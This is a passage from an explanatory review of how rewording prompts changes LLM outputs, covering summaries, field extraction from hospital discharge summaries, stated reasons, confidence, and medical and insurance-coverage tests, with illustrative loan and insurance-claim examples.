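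Rankings changed more than scores. The average Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.68, so about 17 of the 105 pairs of models swapped order when the prompt changed. One model moved seven places. Most of the large moves were in the middle of the table, where a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 moves a model several places. The strongest and weakest groups remained separate under every prompt. Dalerci and colleagues report only averages and rankings, so their results don't show how often a particular law's summary gained or lost a provision.

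Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used human raters and stronger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their default prompt gave guidance on the type of document, the qualities of a good summary and the format. The minimal prompt was one sentence asking for a summary. On 120 documents, raters compared the output of five models with a human-written summary. The table shows how often the human summary won:

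| Condition | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, temperature 0 | 71% | 68% | 42% | 49% |
| Minimal prompt, temperature 0 | 75% | 74% | 50% | 53% |
| Default prompt, temperature 0.3 | 70% | 69% | 45% | 51% |
| Default prompt, temperature 0.7 | 70% | 69% | 42% | 48% |

Removing the guidance made the models do worse on all four qualities by 4 to 8 points, while changing the temperature moved the results by at most 3 points. With 120 documents, some of these differences may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues' main conclusion, that human summaries are more informative and faithful, held in every condition.

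Neither test isolates the effect of wording, because the prompts differ in how much they ask for. A model asked for four named sections should write something different from one asked for a summary, and it should score better if the reference has the same four sections. But more instructions don't always help. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), a pilot with six models and eight papers, the average score was 0.545 with a basic prompt, 0.505 with one set of added instructions and 0.576 with another.

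The effect of extra guidance can also depend on the model. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, had six models rewrite 300 radiology reports for patients. The detailed prompt gave the model the role of a medical communication specialist and instructions on tone and content, while the concise prompt was one sentence. GPT-5 judged the results. Across all the models, the prompt had no significant effect on any of the four measures, but its effect differed significantly between models on every one. For example, these are the shares of summaries in which the judge found a hallucination, meaning content that the report did not contain:

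| Model | Detailed prompt | Concise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| MedGemma | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 71.2% | 61.1% |

The detailed prompt reduced hallucinations for Llama and increased them for Qwen, and only these two differences were statistically significant. A hospital using either model would wrongly conclude from the average that the choice of prompt doesn't matter. The rates are high partly because the definition of a hallucination is strict. In a sample of GPT-5-mini's summaries, 45 of 100 hallucinations were recommendations for follow-up that the report had not made.

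The rates in the table come from a test of whether summaries follow the source when its meaning changes. The researchers replaced clinical terms in the reports, such as "mild" with "severe". GPT-5-mini's summaries failed to reflect 24% of the changes to anatomical terms and 22% of the changes to how certain a diagnosis was. A model whose summaries always leave out such details could look very stable in a test of wording.

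### The same instruction in other words

Few studies reword a summarisation instruction without changing what it asks for. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes a system that summarised clinical trial reports and then decided whether a statement followed from them. Rephrasing the summarisation prompt made no relevant difference to the final decisions, but the paper gives no figures. Its prompts also set different limits on length and style.

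The closest controlled test is in *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for models that write peer reviews of scientific papers. It uses prompts to extract items from a review, such as the small flaws the reviewer pointed out. *PRISM* paraphrased these prompts without changing their content, ran the paraphrases on reviews of 30 papers, and compared the extracted items with those from the original prompts. It also reran the original prompts to measure how much the results varied without rewording.

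| Extracted items | Overlap after paraphrasing | Overlap between repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Small flaws | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Constructive comments | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Paraphrasing the prompt changed the extracted items no more than repeating the same prompt did. That is reassuring about these prompts, but repeated runs already agreed poorly, which can hide an effect of wording, as with the noisy judges in JudgeSense. Extracting items from a review is also easier to specify than summarising one, because the prompt defines what counts as an item, so the result can't show how much rewording would change a summary.

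### Extracting fields from discharge summaries

Many organisations need a form filled in from a document, with fields such as the date of payment or the reason for admission, rather than a summary. Fixed fields make the outputs much easier to compare. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) used such outputs to compare the effect of the prompt with the effects of the model and the form.

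The documents were discharge summaries from a US hospital. The form had 17 flags for matters such as acute kidney injury or a referral for rehabilitation. The model had to mark each flag "yes" if the summary recorded the matter, "no" if it explicitly ruled the matter out, and "not documented" if it did not mention it. The model also had to choose tags for the reason for admission from a list of 47 and pick one as the main reason.

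Murin wrote three prompts for the same form. The first described the task in prose, the second told the model to quote the relevant passages before filling in the fields, and the third was a questionnaire with a separate question for each field. All three asked for the same output, so they are more nearly equivalent than the summarisation prompts above, but the second changed the procedure as well as the wording.

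Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano, ran every prompt at a temperature of zero. The kappas in the table are medians over the flags:

| What changed | Summaries with a different main reason for admission | Kappa on the flags | Kappa with "no" and "not documented" merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with GPT-5.4-nano | 26–32% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Prompt, with GPT-5.4 | 11–12% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
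| Model, with the same prompt | 46–48% | 0.32–0.43 | 0.68–0.70 |

Changing the model had the largest effect. Given the same prompt, the two models chose different main reasons for almost half of the patients, about four times as often as GPT-5.4 changed its choice between prompts. Murin's headline figure for the effect of the prompt, roughly one summary in eight, applies only to GPT-5.4. The figure for the small model was more than one in four, and Murin used that model to process all 331,793 admissions in the database.

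The form caused most of the disagreement on the flags. With GPT-5.4-nano, 69% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented", and only 2% were between "yes" and "no". Most disagreements were therefore about how to label something the documents didn't mention, rather than about what they recorded. Murin acknowledges that merging any two labels reduces disagreement somewhat, and nobody reran the models with a two-way form to check whether their answers would match as closely as the merged ones.

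The larger model did not reduce this confusion. On the flag for acute kidney injury, its agreement between prompts, measured by kappa, was 0.40 lower than the small model's when there were three labels, but 0.06 higher when there were two. It was therefore more consistent about whether a document recorded an injury, but less consistent about how to label the absence of one.

Agreement was high where the categories were concrete. With the small model, the prompts agreed on how independently a patient could function at discharge in 96% to 97% of cases. They agreed on whether the patient's condition was "stable", "improved" or "unchanged" in only 70% to 84%. Disagreements about the reason for admission were also concentrated in vague categories. The questionnaire prompt tagged 17% of documents "other", compared with 26% for the prose prompt and 28% for the prompt that asked for quotations.

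These figures probably understate how much three independently written prompts would differ. Before the main test, Murin found that the questionnaire often produced different answers from the other two prompts and had a model revise it. The revision cut the disagreements it targeted from 547 to 75. The figures could also overstate the effect of wording if some of the remaining disagreement is random variation between runs. Murin attributes all of it to the prompts, models and form because the temperature was zero, but the study reports no repeat runs to confirm this. The study also has no human answer key, so it measures agreement, not accuracy.

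A bank that extracts fields from complaints could have the same problem with a field for whether the customer paid on time. The bank might refuse customers marked "no" and call those marked "not documented". If its prompt led the model to answer "no" when the complaint doesn't say, the bank would refuse people it would have asked for a receipt under a different prompt.

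## How rewording changes stated reasons and confidence

A decision in an audited file usually comes with reasons, and often with some sign of how sure the decision-maker was. Rewording the prompt can change both without changing the decision. A model's rationale is the reasons it states for its answer, which may not be what produced the answer. Its confidence tone is how sure the answer sounds, as shown by hedges such as "probably", emphatic words such as "clearly", or a stated probability. A test that compares only decisions will miss changes in rationale or confidence tone.

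### Same decision, different reasons

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on a $10,000 loan. The applicant spends 45% of her income on existing debts, started her job four months ago and earns a fifth more than she did last year. Under the first wording of the prompt, the model refuses the loan because of the debts. An equivalent prompt could lead to any of these results:

| Decision | Main reason stated | What changed |
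|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Debt payments take 45% of income | Nothing |
| Refuse | The applicant has been in her job for only four months | The reason |
| Approve | Debt payments take 45% of income, which is high but affordable | The decision, on the same factor |
| Approve | The applicant's income has risen by a fifth | Both |

The second row would pass any test that compares only decisions, but it would trouble a reviewer. If the bank's policy caps debt payments at 40% of income and has no rule about time in a job, only the refusal over debts follows the policy. The stated reason also matters to the applicant, who might pay off her debts, apply again and learn that her job was the obstacle. US credit law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons that describe factors the lender actually considered.

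The stated reason can change without either answer being wrong. If the application fails the policy's rules on both debts and time in a job, a prompt that asks for one main reason can get either one as the answer. Asking for every reason for refusal would remove that source of variation.

### Measuring the overlap between reasons

To measure how much the reasons change, a tester can take four steps:

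1. List the factors in each rationale, and note whether each counts for or against the applicant.
2. Match factors that mean the same thing, such as "a debt-to-income ratio of 45%" and "nearly half her income goes on loans".
3. Calculate the overlap for each pair of wordings that led to the same decision.
4. Calculate the same overlap for repeated runs of one wording, as a repeat baseline.

The overlap is:

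overlap = factors in both rationales / factors in either rationale

Suppose one rationale lists debts, time in the job and the size of the loan, and another lists debts, time in the job and a missed payment. They share two of the four factors, so the overlap is 0.5. This suggests that rewording changed the stated reasons only if rationales from repeated runs of the same wording overlap more. The third step leaves out pairs with different decisions because a model that switches to approval will naturally cite different factors.

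Overlap gives every factor equal weight, so the tester should also record which factor the rationale treats as decisive. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put the same legal questions to models 20 times each. When runs reached opposite conclusions, they had simply weighed the arguments or interests differently, so two opposing rationales could list exactly the same factors.

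Scores that skip the list of factors can hide large changes. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, compare each explanation with one written by an expert, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They then calculate stability across three paraphrases of a prompt:

paraphrase stability = 1 − variance of the three similarities

They use the same formula for five repeats of a prompt. In one of their examples, a model's first explanation was coherent, with a similarity of 0.87, and its fifth was gibberish, with a similarity of 0.32. If the other three had also scored 0.87, the stability would be 0.95, a high score for a model that produced gibberish one time in five. The formula can also miss a change in the stated reasons. An explanation that cites only the debts and one that cites only the new job could be equally similar to the expert's, and the variance would be zero.

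### How much stated reasons vary

Reasons can vary a great deal even when nobody rewords the prompt. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four LLM judges check the output of two simulated human resources tools, one that drafts performance reviews and one that writes career statements. The judges answered questions such as whether a text kept to its word limit, and gave a justification each time. Software then extracted the number, quotation or assertion at the core of each justification and grouped those that were nearly identical. Shergadwala measured the stability of the reasons as the share of runs in the largest group.

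The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but the reasons often didn't:

| What the judge checked | Stability of the reasons across repeats |
|---|---|
| Specific items, such as required phrases | Over 90% |
| Subjective qualities, such as tone | 35% to 83% |
| Quantities, such as word counts | As low as about 19% |

For example, a judge might report that a text is within its 200-word limit because it has 155 words, and in the next run because it has 162. Both counts support the verdict, but at least one is wrong, and a reviewer who counts the words will find the mistake. The grouping was strict enough to separate a count of 155 from one of 156. For subjective qualities, it may also have separated two phrasings of the same reason, so the 35% may overstate the change.

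Shergadwala used identical prompts in every run, so these figures are baselines for repeated runs and don't measure the effect of rewording. They show that a model that almost never changes its verdict may still give reasons that agree very little from run to run.

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns in medical questions and compared GPT-4.1's reasoning across three versions, each with about 23,000 items. The average similarity between versions was about 0.85. For each comparison, they read 200 pairs from near the bottom 5% of similarity. In 162 to 167 of these, the reasoning emphasized a different clinical factor, and in 5 to 12 its tone changed. A pair could evidently count under more than one heading, since the totals across all headings exceed 200.

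This is weak evidence about paraphrase because a patient's sex can be medically relevant, the 200 pairs came from the least similar part of the data, and the paper reports no baseline for repeated runs of the same prompt. Ghosh and colleagues stress that reasoning can shift while the diagnosis stays the same, but in three of their four printed examples the final answer also changes. In one example, the first rationale relies on calcified plaques in a chest X-ray, and the second omits them from its list of X-ray findings. The benchmark also includes versions of each question with one clinical detail deleted, so the two prompts in that example may not have contained the same facts.

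A rationale can also fail to support its verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) used GPT-4o to label rationales that contradicted the verdict or were too vague to justify it. On one set of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 60 such rationales when asked for a verdict and an explanation, and 89 when given a longer prompt focused on repairing the code. GPT-4o's count rose from 10 to 17. The two prompts were not equivalent, because the longer one asked for more. Still, a tester who is already extracting reasons can easily check whether each one supports the decision.

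None of these experiments combines true paraphrases, a comparison of the factors cited, and a baseline from repeating the same prompt. Repeating a prompt unchanged sometimes changes the reasons a model gives for the same decision, so rewording presumably does too, but these results don't show how much more change rewording causes.

### Whether the reasons drove the decision

A model's stated reasons can be consistent without reliably showing what its decision depended on. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this with seven open models that had to name the legal authority behind each verdict. The models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the task. The researchers then changed the authority but kept the facts of each case the same. For example, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention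 on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which bans torture.

For the six models with published results on this pair of articles, the verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases. One reason the rates are not higher is that half of the 30 cases involved no violation of Article 8 to begin with, so for many of them "no violation" was probably the right answer both times. On another task, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. At most 22% of answers changed, but a model that had read the text properly would have little reason to change its answer. The results therefore show only that naming the right authority does not prove that the verdict depended on it.

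Comparing the reasons a model gives under two wordings doesn't reliably show whether its grounds for the decision changed, because the stated reasons may not be the actual grounds. A more direct check on the loan is to lower the applicant's debt payments from 45% of income to 20% and run the case again. If the model now approves, the debts mattered. If it still refuses, they may not have mattered, although the new job could be enough for a refusal by itself.

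Asking for reasons can also change the decision. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On 100 posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the prompt asked for the explanation before the verdict rather than after. When the models judged the full set of 2,939 posts repeatedly with the same prompt, the verdicts differed for 8.3% of posts. The smaller set had a larger share of posts whose verdicts change easily, so the true gap is probably narrower. Still, a bank that moves "explain your decision" from the end of its template to the beginning should test the decisions again.

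### Three measures of confidence

A model's confidence can mean at least three things. It can mean a stated percentage, which the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. It can mean the hedges and emphatic words in the answer, which appear whether or not the prompt asks. It can also mean a token probability, which the model computes for the token that gives the decision, such as YES or NO. The model generates the stated percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, rather than copying it from the token probability, so the two can differ widely.

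Suppose an insurer asks a model whether a policy covers a leaking roof. Any claim with a stated confidence below 80% goes to a claims handler, and the rest are settled automatically. In this made-up case, two equivalent prompts produce these results:

| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Explanation | "The damage was probably caused by wear." | "The damage was clearly caused by wear." |
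| Stated confidence | 70% | 95% |
| Token probability of the refusal | 91% | 90% |
| What happens next | A claims handler reviews the claim | The customer gets a refusal letter |

The decision is the same under both wordings, so a test of decisions alone would show perfect consistency. But only the customer whose claim is processed under the first wording gets a human review, in which the handler might catch a wrong refusal. Even where a person reads every answer, the word "clearly" may discourage them from checking the cause of the leak. The insurer should therefore test the route each claim takes as well as its decision.

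### How steady a stated percentage is

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured how confidence varies when the answer stays the same. They tested 11 models on 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. For each question, they kept only the wordings that produced an answer equivalent to the one from the default prompt, then calculated:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence across those wordings

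The first test varied the instruction to answer, for example between "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Robustness was 0.986, so stated confidence typically varied by only about 1.4 percentage points. The second test varied the request for confidence in seven ways, which included requesting a number from 0 to 1, from 0 to 10 or as a percentage, swapping "probability" for "confidence" or "certainty", and offering a list of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Robustness fell to 0.913, so stated confidence typically varied by about 8.7 points.

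Part of that larger figure comes from converting phrases into numbers. The researchers counted "almost certain" as 95%, so a model that answered "100%" to one request and "almost certain" to another would appear to vary even if it meant the same thing. Confidence tended to agree more closely across different numerical scales and near-synonyms than it did with the lists of phrases. Larger models were steadier than those with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

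A variation of 8.7 points matters near a cut-off. If the stated confidence for a claim followed a bell curve with a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 8.7 points, it would fall below the insurer's 80% limit 28% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, it would almost never do so. Real variation is less regular, because an average can combine many cases where confidence never changes with a few where it changes a lot.

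Xia and colleagues report that a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model, asked which element has the symbol Ti, gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings of the instruction, but stated 100% confidence under five of them and 0% under the other five. In another of their examples, the stability of a model's confidence depended on how it was measured. A smaller Qwen model stated 95% confidence in its answer under all ten wordings. But when the researchers asked whether the answer was true, the probability of the token "True" was about 100% five times and about 0% five times.

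Newer models may be steadier, although the evidence is limited. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The two requests therefore ranked the answers similarly, but they may have produced different numbers. If one request lowered every score by 10 points, the correlation would still be 1, yet every claim between 80% and 90% would fall below the insurer's limit.

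How a prompt presents an answer can also affect a model's confidence in it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asks models how confident they are in an answer shown either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. It finds excess confidence in answers shown as the model's own. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) has models check their own answers and uses the result as a measure of confidence. It tried only two versions of the checking prompt, but the measure was sensitive to wording in some settings, especially on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA.

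Token probabilities indicate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it, but they also depend on wording. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), the probabilities that models gave to the answer options correlated only weakly between paraphrases of a sentence, with an average correlation below 0.2. The one exception was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, whose correlation was above 0.71.

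### Steady confidence can be uninformative

If a model always gives its confidence as 95%, rewording the prompt won't change that figure, but the figure won't help the insurer tell right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters come close to this. When asked simply for a percentage, they give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. With such a model, the insurer's rule would send hardly any claims to a person.

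The results from Xia and colleagues show the same problem on a larger scale. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.98, but it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 61 percentage points (a calibration error of 0.61). Stated confidence also hardly changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning to the same question. Two conflicting answers can't both have a 95% chance of being correct, so a confidence score ought to change when the answer does.

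### Whether the same hedge means the same thing

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that a hedge such as "probably" does not mark answers with roughly the same accuracy everywhere, which makes hedges less useful for judging answers. Models did not keep a consistent ranking of hedges and emphatic words from one dataset to another. For example, an insurer might find that answers with "likely" are right more often than answers with "probably" on roof claims, but less often on car claims, so it could not apply one rule about the words to both. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews other work with a similar conclusion. That work found that hedges appear often in models' answers but do not reliably show how certain the model is.

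The study of Reddit posts measured how rewording changes these words. van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted confident words, such as "clearly" and "definitely", and hedges, such as "seems" and "perhaps", in each explanation:

net stance = (confident words − hedges) per 100 words

They then compared the explanations for original and rewritten posts. A positive change means that the explanation sounds more confident:

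| Change to the post | Change in net stance |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as an irrelevant detail | −0.025 to 0 |
| Rewritten in the first person without the forum's jargon | +0.048 |
| Rewritten in the third person | +0.082 |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the shift after a change of perspective as substantial, but it is small in absolute terms. A change of 0.082 per 100 words is one extra confident word, or one hedge fewer, in about 1,200 words. If an explanation is 100 words long, about one in twelve would change by a single word. As with accuracy, the average may hide larger changes in opposite directions. The rewrites in the first and third person also changed 24.3% of verdicts, so some of the change in tone may come from explanations of a different verdict. The result is evidence that perspective affects tone a little on average, not that "probably" often becomes "clearly" while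 the decision stays the same.

### Tone in the PBSS study

In June 2025, Li and colleagues suggested that a model might hedge, speculate or add warnings in reply to one of the two hypothetical MRI requests from the first section but not the other. Their actual experiment covered ten tasks, including explaining why movement blurs boundaries in an MRI scan, and each task had five sets of 15 rewordings.

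Their measure, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS), is the distance between the embeddings of two replies:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the two replies

Average drift was lowest for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.42, and highest for GPT-Neo, at 0.65. Both models are now very old. The instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, generally drifted less than the earlier models.

PBSS can't show that a model became more or less cautious, because it doesn't count hedges or warnings, and two replies can be far apart because one is longer or uses a different example. Li and colleagues ran their models at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.3 but don't report how much replies varied when the same prompt was repeated, so random variation may account for some of the drift. Some of their rewordings also changed the register from formal to conversational, placed the task in a new scenario or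 used broken text, so a change in the style of the reply may have been appropriate.

The MRI requests are only partly equivalent. A walk-through should be longer than a brief explanation, and a trainee may need a warning about the limits of the scan that a qualified doctor would not. But both requests concern the same scan, so if one reply calls a shadow "probably harmless" and the other "clearly harmless", nothing in the requests justifies the difference. A tester could therefore expect the replies to match in the finding and its certainty, but not in length, teaching style or number of warnings.

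### Disagreement between paraphrases as a sign of uncertainty

A tester can put the same case to a model in several wordings and see how often the answers agree, instead of asking the model how sure it is. If four of five wordings lead the model to refuse a claim and one leads it to pay, the agreement is 80%. This doesn't mean the refusal has an 80% chance of being right. To estimate that chance, the insurer would have to run the same test on past claims with known answers and see how often a four-to-one majority was correct.

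The probability a model gives an answer, and how much its answers vary across repeats, give some warning of how sensitive it is to wording. Zhuo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive when they gave the correct answer a higher probability. In the Reddit study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 posts 15 times each. The predicted chance that a changed version of a post would flip the verdict was 15% to 25% when a model's verdicts hardly varied across repeats, and 35% to 55% when they varied a lot. Because even a steady verdict can flip, testing paraphrases adds information that repeats don't provide. Some of the changed versions also contained new claims that may justify a different verdict, such as that friends had taken the narrator's side.

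A model's verdict may also be less stable when its reasoning shows it double-checking its conclusion. van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested reasoning models on 1,200 versions of the posts, using three task set-ups. When a model's reasoning included such a check every time, its verdicts matched across all three set-ups in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Difficult cases probably cause both the checking and the disagreement. Reviewers should therefore not treat double-checking in a rationale as evidence that the decision is especially secure.

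Disagreement fails as a warning when a model is steadily wrong. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that several of the models with the most consistent answers across paraphrases had low accuracy. If a model has misread the policy's exclusion for storm damage, it may refuse the same valid claim under every wording. Here are made-up results for 1,000 claims with five wordings each:

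| | Claims | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five wordings agree | 850 | 120 | 14% |
| The wordings disagree | 150 | 80 | 53% |

Sending the 150 disputed claims to staff would be worthwhile, because more than half of those decisions are wrong. But it would catch only 80 of the 200 errors. The other 120 would go out unnoticed, because every wording agrees on those claims. Chejarla's procedure from the first section had the same limit. To find such errors, the insurer has to send staff a random sample of the undisputed claims.

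## Evidence from medical and legal work

Two clinical studies from 2026, which share a lead author, tested whether models give the same answers when medical questions are reworded. One study checked much more carefully than the other that the rewording kept the meaning. Neither tested whether the changed answers would have affected a patient's care.

| | *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (May) | *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (June) |
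|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted to medicine | GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT, BioBERT |
| Cases | 200 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (US licensing exam) and DiagnosisQA | 100 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA for each type of prompt |
| Rewording | 1,761 versions of ten types | Medical synonyms, and changes of structure or phrase |
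| Check of equivalence | Three entailment models, two LLM judges and a clinician | Embeddings and a medical synonym tool |
| Rewordings that changed the answer | 7% to 17%, depending on model and dataset | Not reported |
| Questions with a flip in correctness | 15% to 37% | Not reported |
| Effect on care | Not tested | Not tested |

### Two tests on medical exam questions

For the May study, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each question, for example by expanding abbreviations, replacing clinical terms with everyday ones or changing active verbs to passive. Its instructions prohibited changes to numbers, doses, negation, timing, severity or the side of the body affected. The answer options stayed the same. Of 2,000 versions, 1,776 passed an entailment test in both directions, and the clinician rejected 15 of those. The 99% approval rate is reassuring if the clinician was attentive, but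 the paper mentions no planted errors to check this.

The models were weak by current standards. The best got 72% of the MedQA questions right, and the small Qwen2.5-1.5B got 29%. Qwen2.5-1.5B had the lowest share of MedQA questions on which its answers switched between right and wrong, 15%, probably because many of its answer changes were from one wrong option to another.

All the models ran in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits. When the researchers repeated the test on eight of them at full precision, the share of rewordings that changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer on DiagnosisQA fell from 7% to 3%. The share of questions on which rewording changed whether its answer was correct fell from 20% to 12%. Most of the other changes were smaller, and a few were increases. A hospital that compresses a model to run it on its own computers should therefore test the compressed version.

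Asking the question in a different way and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones changed the most answers, while using abbreviations or the passive voice changed fewer. Medical training didn't reliably make models more stable. Of 14 comparisons between a general model and a medical model of the same family and size, only one showed a statistically significant difference in how often answers changed, and in that one the medical model was less stable. There is about an even chance of getting at least one significant difference in 14 comparisons by luck.

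The June study is much harder to interpret. According to its conclusion, accuracy fell from 98–99% on the original questions to 94–95% after structural changes, but its results table has no accuracy figures. The nearest match in the table is the share of valid responses, which fell from 98–99% to 93–95%, but the conclusion lists that as a separate measure. The stated accuracy is also surprisingly high, since no model in the May study scored above 80% on either of its datasets.

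The rewording in the June study also does not always preserve meaning. One synonym replacement turns "fever" into "pyrexia", which means the same thing, but another turns "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, into "stethoscope". The procedure for changing sentence structure also replaces medical terms with related ones, and rearranging the sentence is optional. Some of the fall may therefore reflect changes in the facts of the case.

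The paper includes one example that would matter to a patient. A 72-year-old smoker has a cough, more sputum than before and shortness of breath. The model correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) at first, but after the case was restructured it diagnosed pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. These conditions need different treatment. The example gives only the original case and the model's replies, so a reader can't check that the reworded case described the same patient. In a reply to another version, the model mentioned a "known history of COPD", which was not in the original case, so either the rewording added it or the model made it up.

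A proper test of the effect on care would have clinicians judge whether each pair of conflicting answers would lead to different drugs, tests or urgency of treatment. Exam questions make this difficult because many of the wrong options are ones no doctor would act on.

### When a different answer may be right

Some changes in wording also change the clinical information in a prompt. "I fainted and hit my head" suggests a problem with the heart or blood pressure, while "I hit my head and fainted" suggests a head injury. Hesitancy can matter too, as in "I think I took all my tablets". A model that changes its answer in response to such differences may be doing what a good doctor would do.

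Researchers don't always separate changes in wording from changes in meaning. The June study gives "sharp chest pain" and "chest discomfort" as an example of phrasing that can lead to conflicting diagnoses, but a doctor would want to know which one the patient had. Reordering a list of symptoms is usually harmless if each one has a date, but without dates the order may be the only sign of what came first. Before running the model, a tester should ask a clinician which changes ought to affect the answer.

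Patients' questions can also lean towards a particular answer. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on pairs such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Both questions came with the same summaries of clinical trials, so the replies could reasonably differ in tone but not in the results they reported. An LLM judge recorded whether each reply said the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it, left it unchanged or had an uncertain effect.

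Replies to the positively and negatively framed questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the same question was repeated. So 24% of pairs disagreed even when the question was identical, and changing the framing added about four points of disagreement. The models ran at their default temperatures, and mistakes by the judge could also have lowered both agreement figures.

Comparing the text of the replies would have missed the effect of framing, because the average embedding similarity was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the positive and negative pairs than for the repeats. The effect grew in longer conversations, where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view. It did not differ significantly between technical and plain language.

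Some of the paired questions differ in more than framing. In one pair, the patient reports that a doctor says the treatment will work in one version and that it won't in the other. A doctor who has examined the patient may know something the trials can't show, so this pair doesn't test wording alone.

Yun and colleagues also cite a study that comes closer to measuring the effect on care. In that study, changes to tone, grammar and demographic details shifted treatment recommendations by 7% to 9% on average. But demographic details can be a good reason to change a treatment, so that range doesn't isolate the effect of wording either.

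### Nine ways to ask about one insurance policy

US judges often interpret a contract or statute by asking how ordinary people would understand its words. In a 2024 case about whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" work covered installing an in-ground trampoline, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and discussed their replies in a separate opinion. Legal interpretation is therefore a natural place to test the effects of rewording, because a small change in the question put to a chatbot could affect who pays.

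Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 scenarios based on real insurance policies. Each scenario described a policy and a loss, and asked whether the policy covered the loss. The researchers put every scenario to each model using nine different questions, and took the more probable of the two possible answers each time. They then found the majority judgment across the nine questions for each scenario and model. The last column below, calculated from their counts, gives the share of the 2,070 scenario and model combinations in which each question produced the minority judgment.

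| Question | Disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
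| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

All nine questions led to the same judgment in only nine of the 2,070 combinations. Many models were probably repeating the same answer word, so the inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean that the legal questions were close. A model that always answers "yes" and always picks option A would find John covered under five of the questions and not covered under the other four, whatever the policy said. One small Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios.

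GPT-4, the strongest model tested, did better. At least seven of its nine judgments agreed on 125 scenarios, but all nine agreed on only five scenarios. Two of the questions picked at random would have produced different judgments 31% of the time.

The double negatives make these rates higher than ordinary rewording would. "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people too, as Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge, and insurers are unlikely to ask it. But even without the four most disruptive questions, the answers to the rest all agreed on only 33% of items. Negation also affects models' answers outside insurance. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) audited 23 models on 14 ethical decisions, focusing on sensitivity to negation, and found open-source models 2.2 times as fragile as commercial ones.

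The insurance test mostly used models with little training beyond predicting text, because Newsom and others had argued that the amount of text in a model's training makes it a good guide to ordinary usage. The results are strong evidence against that argument, but they tell us less about current products. In a later study on similar material, Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording in its reasoning mode, though its judgments still didn't match people's well.

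### Other legal tests

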